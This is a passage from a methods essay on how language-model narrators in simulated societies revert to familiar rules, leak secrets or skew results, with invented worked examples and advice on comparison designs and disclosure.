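Training on the text games took about 200 GPU-hours and required the true next state for every example. Getting those states for an invented village means programming the village first, so training makes sense mainly for a narrator meant to follow written rules in many different worlds. Wu and colleagues leave open whether their gains extend to counterfactual reasoning about unfamiliar actions.

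*PhysEditWorld* (2026) provides evidence from altered physics, but in video. In its test, the player is at the edge of a roof and the forward key is held down. Before training on scenes with edited gravity, the video model LingBotWorld kept the player near the edge. After training, the player fell in a way that depended on the requested gravity. However, before training the model failed even with Earth's gravity, so the example doesn't show that training overcame a familiar rule.

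Gaps in the training data can teach a model new mistakes. Wu and colleagues' robot video model predicted successful grasps even when the arm was some distance from the object, probably because the data contained no failed grasps. Similarly, if villagers swap all their grain every day in the training runs, the data will contain no examples of idle grain halving. The builder should also test the model on altered rules it was not trained on. If it succeeds only on the rules in its training data, it has memorised those worlds rather than learned to follow a rule document.

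### When the narrator gives the rule away

Researchers sometimes want agents to discover the altered rule for themselves. In that case, restating the rule to the narrator on every turn creates a risk that the narrator will reveal it to the agents.

A narrator can reveal a secret by mentioning it in a denial. In a game based on *Toy Story*, Ma and colleagues' list of facts stated that Woody and the other toys did not yet know about Buzz Lightyear. The narrator then told Woody that nothing revealed the presence of Buzz Lightyear, which gave him the name. If a prompt states that Ana doesn't know idle grain halves, the narrator might make the same mistake and write that she "does not suspect that leaving her grain alone has shrunk it".

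Separating the ruling from the prose offers some protection, because the call that writes the description can receive the new amount of grain without the rule. But without the reason for the loss, that call may suggest a familiar cause, for example by mentioning mouse droppings. The detective-game study counts invented clues as errors if players can't investigate them with the available evidence. In the village, Ana might spend a week setting traps for mice that don't exist, and a researcher might conclude that she was slow to learn. The prompt should therefore tell the narrator to give no cause for the loss, and the check should confirm that the description gives none.

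The same study uses structured knowledge trees to control what the game reveals and when. For the village, the builder could specify that agents learn an amount when they count the sacks, and who handed over grain if they saw it happen. The narrator would never state the rule, but an agent could work it out and tell others.

### When the altered rule spreads too far

A narrator that receives constant reminders about halving may halve things the rule doesn't cover, such as firewood, or grain that changed hands that day. It could also apply the idea loosely, making unused tools rust overnight and neglected friendships fade. *ConWriter*'s list of forbidden changes suggests a safeguard. Each ruling can state that firewood, tools and exchanged grain keep their amounts, and code can reject any change to them that has no other cause.

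The builder should count these errors separately, because the reversion rate doesn't include them. Suppose a new prompt reduces reversions on idle grain from 24% to 6% but increases wrongful halving of exchanged grain from 2% to 20%. If the agents have adapted well, a run might include 10 turns with idle grain and 50 with exchanged grain. In that run, the prompt would prevent about 2 reversions but add 9 wrongful halvings, making exchange look much less useful than it should.

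## Telling the agents' behaviour from the narrator's influence

When the narrator reverts to real-world rules, it changes what the agents experience, so a researcher can mistake the narrator's habits for the agents'. For example, if idle grain isn't supposed to last overnight but the narrator lets it survive, villagers who build granaries are adapting correctly, even though they seem to be copying human villages against their own interest.

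The narrator can also make a good solution fail. Neighbours who swap their whole stocks every day lose nothing overnight, but few stories contain people who trade equal amounts of grain every afternoon, so the narrator may instead have the cart overturn or Tomas accuse Mara of giving short measure. Neither event breaks the grain rule, so the reversion rate doesn't include them. After a few such afternoons the agents may give up, and the researcher may report that they can't sustain cooperation.

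The effect of even a harmless detail of the setting can be mistaken for a trait of the agents. In *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change*, some of the agents' objections to the worm experiment arose because the researchers had started everyone's day in a library. Agents going from there to a research study adopted academic personas and worried about research ethics. Starting each agent somewhere that suited its character removed this bias.

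### Comparisons that separate the causes

Probes test single turns, but these problems develop over a whole run. To find out where a result comes from, a researcher can change one part of the simulation and run it again:

| Runs to compare | What a difference suggests |
|---|---|
| The same agents under a coded and a narrated game master | The result depends on who decides outcomes |
| Two models, each tried as the agents and as the narrator | The result depends on the model in one of the roles |
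| Scripted agents and language model agents under the same narrator | The result depends on how the agents choose |
| The altered village and an ordinary one under the same game master | The agents respond to the rule as that game master enforces it |

The same narrator should write the descriptions in both the coded and narrated runs. Otherwise one group of agents reads stories while the other reads bare numbers, and the difference in style alone might affect their behaviour. A researcher can test the effect of style separately by keeping the rules fixed and changing only the prose. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (2026) uses a similar design, with three games that share a decision structure but tell different stories. One is about a disease outbreak on an island, and another is about a diamond theft in a Victorian mansion.

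Trying two models in both roles requires four sets of runs. If granaries are common whenever one particular model narrates, no matter which model plays the villagers, the narrator is the likely cause. This comparison is impossible when one model plays both roles, as Gemma 2 did in the attitude-change simulations. Those simulations could still compare different agents under the same game master. When the experimenter assigned agents to eat the worm, those based on psychological theories did so in 60% to 86% of runs, and the one without a theory never did. The theories clearly mattered, but the comparison can't show how much the game master contributed.

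Replacing the agents with scripts removes their judgement from the simulation. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026) ran rule-based agents in the same sustainability game as its language model agents, to separate the game's dynamics from the models' choices. In the village, a script could have everyone swap all their grain every day for a month. If the swaps keep failing, or a granary appears that no script builds, the narrator is responsible.

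### Granaries in 14 narrated runs and 5 coded runs

In an invented example, a researcher runs the altered village 40 times with the same agents, using a narrator to decide outcomes in 20 runs and code in the other 20. Villagers build a granary in 14 of the narrated runs (70%) and 5 of the coded runs (25%).

The difference is 45 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 14 to 66. If the choice of game master had no effect, a gap this large in either direction would occur by chance about 1% of the time. The game master probably affects how often granaries appear. The 70% in the narrated runs describes the agents and the narrator together, so a paper based only on those runs could not present it as a fact about the agents.

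The difference doesn't show how the narrator produced the extra granaries. The narrator may have preserved idle grain, made swaps fail, or had a merchant recommend storage. The order of events in the logs can narrow this down. If idle grain survived before anyone proposed a granary, its survival may have prompted the building. If it survived only afterwards, it can't have prompted the building, but it may explain why the villagers kept the granary.

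A stronger test would be a third set of runs in which code calculates the amount of grain and the narrator decides everything else. If granaries then appear in about 5 of 20 runs, the wrong amounts were probably the main cause. If they still appear in about 14, the researcher should look at the other events.

Researchers can measure the effect of a single reversion by replaying a saved run. *Language as Trait, Politeness as Strategy* (2026) used this method to study how one player's wording affects decisions in social-deduction games. The study saved 30 games at the start of each day, then replayed the days with one player's speech rewritten. Because the model could answer the same prompt differently each time, the study also replayed each day with the speech unchanged to measure this variation. In the village example, a researcher could save the run just before Ana opens her granary, then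 continue it 20 times with 16 sacks inside and 20 times with 8.

The 45-point difference also does not explain the five coded granaries. The villagers may have copied human villages, failed to connect the loss with leaving grain idle, or wanted a building where they could meet to exchange grain.

An ordinary village shows whether the narrator simply likes granaries. Suppose the results, also invented, are:

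| Who decides outcomes | Ordinary village | Altered village | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 15 of 20 | 5 of 20 | 50 points |
| Narrator | 16 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 10 points |

In the ordinary village, the two game masters differ by only 5 points, so the narrator doesn't generally produce many extra granaries. The altered rule reduces granaries by 50 points under code but by only 10 under the narrator. A researcher with only the narrated runs would conclude that the agents barely respond to the rule, although they respond strongly when code enforces it. However, the 40-point difference between these reductions has a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 78 points, so 20 runs of each kind are barely enough to detect it.

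### Why runs are the unit of analysis

Turns within a run are not independent. Once a granary is built, every villager can use it, and each day's choices depend on what happened the day before. Suppose each run lasts 30 days and every granary is built on the first day. A researcher who counts days with a granary gets 420 of 600 in the narrated runs and 150 of 600 in the coded ones. The difference is still 45 points, but a formula that assumes independent observations now gives an interval of about 40 to 50 points. That interval is too narrow because the evidence still comes from 40 villages.

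*I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru, 2026), a Concordia study of corruption in simulated governments, avoids this mistake. A judge model scored 28,112 pieces of transcript, but the paper reports the share of runs with at least one violation, partly because rates per piece depend on where the transcript is cut. Each condition had only 8 to 12 runs, which is a much more realistic measure of the amount of evidence than the number of pieces. Longer runs have more chances to contain the outcome being counted, whether a violation or a granary, so all runs in a comparison should have the same length.

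### What happens when researchers swap the environment

The closest published comparisons involve single agents doing tasks under familiar rules. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond State Consistency*, had agents play 200 text-adventure tasks in a coded game and in a version simulated by a small language model trained on that game. The agent Qwen3-32B solved 97% of the tasks in the coded game and all of them in the simulated one. But only 49% of the tasks succeeded when the researchers took its actions from the simulated game and replayed them in the coded one.

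GPT-5 solved all 200 tasks in both the simulation and the coded game. Qwen3-0.6B, a much weaker agent, solved 85 in the simulation and none in the coded game. Huang and colleagues attribute the false successes to a "too easy simulator", which may leave out obstacles or relax constraints. A narrator that preserves idle grain makes the village too easy in the same way. The size of the error depended on the agent, so a researcher can't measure a narrator's influence with one set of agents and subtract it from the results of another.

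An agent's success rate can also depend on which model simulates the environment. In Li and colleagues' experiments, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 56% of science tasks in the coded environment. It completed 39% when a trained Qwen model simulated the environment and 58% when a trained Llama model did.

Simulated customers are closer to the background villagers that a narrator plays. In *UserProxyBench*, Jain and Sandhu (2026) kept GPT-5.5 as the customer-service agent and had seven models play the customer in 375 tasks. GPT-5.5's average score ranged from 64.4% to 79.6% across the seven customer models, though chance may account for some of the spread because each model played each task only once. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) found a gap of nearly 9 points between two versions of Claude Sonnet as the customer.

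The most common fault in Jain and Sandhu's test was that customers volunteered information before the agent asked. This hardly changed the success rate, but in successful conversations the agent made about one fewer tool call on average. In the village, a talkative merchant might tell Ana that swapping saves grain. The researcher could then credit the agents with discovering this, because the final outcome would not show that the merchant had helped.

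Standard quality checks may miss such help. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) made a simulated user give one agent more favourable feedback than the others. This changed the agents' scores and ranking, but none of the three evaluation suites it tested detected the favouritism.

None of these experiments involved a society of agents or an altered rule, and nobody appears to have published a test that swaps the game master while keeping a simulated society the same. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru found that corruption usually depended more on the structure of the government than on the model. With GPT-5 mini playing the officials, 30% of runs under one structure had a violation, compared with 87.5% under another. They told the game master only to react to what agents did, and kept anti-corruption charters out of its prompt. Even so, they acknowledge that they can't rule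 out that its handling of disputes and observations contributed to the difference.

### A 2024 comparison of house building and trade

Dizaji (2024), in *Incentives to Build Houses, Trade Houses, or Trade House Building Skills*, simulated similar economies in a coded environment and in Concordia. Both had six agents, half of them expert builders and half novices. They used wood, stone and iron to build houses, and could also trade houses or building skill. A central planner set taxes, which paid for new supplies of the three materials. Three governing systems differed in who chose the materials:

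- **Full-Libertarian:** each agent decided how to invest its own taxes.
- **Semi-Libertarian/Utilitarian:** the agents voted, and the planner followed the result.
- **Full-Utilitarian:** the planner decided alone.

The coded version extended the AI-Economist, a simulation that uses multi-agent reinforcement learning. Its agents and planner start without a strategy and learn from repeated play which actions earn more reward. In the Concordia version, the game master also acted as the planner, and a new component tracked possessions, skills, votes and taxes.

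In the coded economy, the ratio of house building to trade in houses or skill was highest under the voting system. In Concordia, the result depended on the game master's goal. When the goal was equality, agents seemed to build more houses and trade more skill under the Full-Utilitarian system. When the goal was productivity, building and both kinds of trade seemed highest under the Full-Libertarian system.

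Too much else changed between the two versions to attribute this disagreement to the game master. The coded agents had learned to maximise a reward, while the Concordia agents acted on a language model's prediction of what such a person would do. The planners had different goals, since the coded one never pursued equality or productivity alone. One version measured ratios of building to trading, and the other measured the amount of each separately. Dizaji also ran each combination of settings only once, with ten coded runs and six Concordia runs, and presents the work as exploratory.

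To isolate the game master's influence, a researcher would need to run the same language model agents many times in each economy, with the same planner and outcome measure.

### The objection that code has an author too

A coded village allows only what its programmer foresaw. Suppose the code requires 40 planks for a granary, while the narrator lets anyone with a free afternoon build one. The coded villages will have fewer granaries regardless of what happens to the grain. Treating them as the true version would replace the narrator's assumptions with the programmer's.

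The best reply is that readers can inspect the code's assumptions and test them. A critic who suspects that the line about planks affected the result can change it and run the villages again. With a narrator, the critic can edit the prompt but can't read what else the model will assume. Also, if 15 of 20 coded runs of the ordinary village end with a granary, the planks can't be much of an obstacle.

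This reply doesn't fully answer the objection, because the code has no line to inspect for an action that the author never thought of. For example, villagers might try to protect their grain by cooking it all in a common pot each evening, and the code would reject the attempt. The researcher should therefore record every rejected action. If villagers tried the common pot in 9 of 20 coded runs, those runs are poor evidence about whether agents can find alternatives to granaries.

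A rigorous coded environment can also lend undeserved credibility to agents whose behaviour nobody has properly tested, a problem Taillandier and colleagues call "physics washing". Code that halves the grain correctly every night doesn't show that Ana behaves like a person. Even for exploratory work, Taillandier and colleagues want the main pattern to hold under new random seeds, reworded prompts and a change of model.

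### What a paper should disclose

Readers need enough information to repeat the comparisons and check the narrator's part in the result. A paper about a narrated counterfactual world should therefore include:

- **Rules:** the full rule document, the date the researchers fixed it, and every later change with the reason for it. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* is a good example, because it describes what went wrong in early simulations and which memories and instructions the researchers added in response.
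- **Prompts:** every prompt the game master receives, including the library's defaults, along with the software version and any changes to the code.
- **Models:** the model and settings for the agents, the game master and the judge, listed separately. Vedanta S P and Kumaraguru's summary of their runs lists models for the agents and the judge but not for the game master. If the game master used the same model as the agents, changing the agents' model also changed the game master. Accidental settings matter too. Jain and Sandhu disclose that one simulated customer ran without extended reasoning because their software didn't pass on the setting.
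- **Logs:** attempted actions, event statements, observations and stored quantities for every run, including runs the researchers excluded.
- **Reversion rates:** the results of the probes and of the actual runs, for each rule separately, with the number of turns and the method of scoring. The paper should also report how many runs contained a reversion before the outcome of interest. If idle grain survived in 11 of the 14 narrated villages before anyone built a granary, readers need to know that as well as the average rate.
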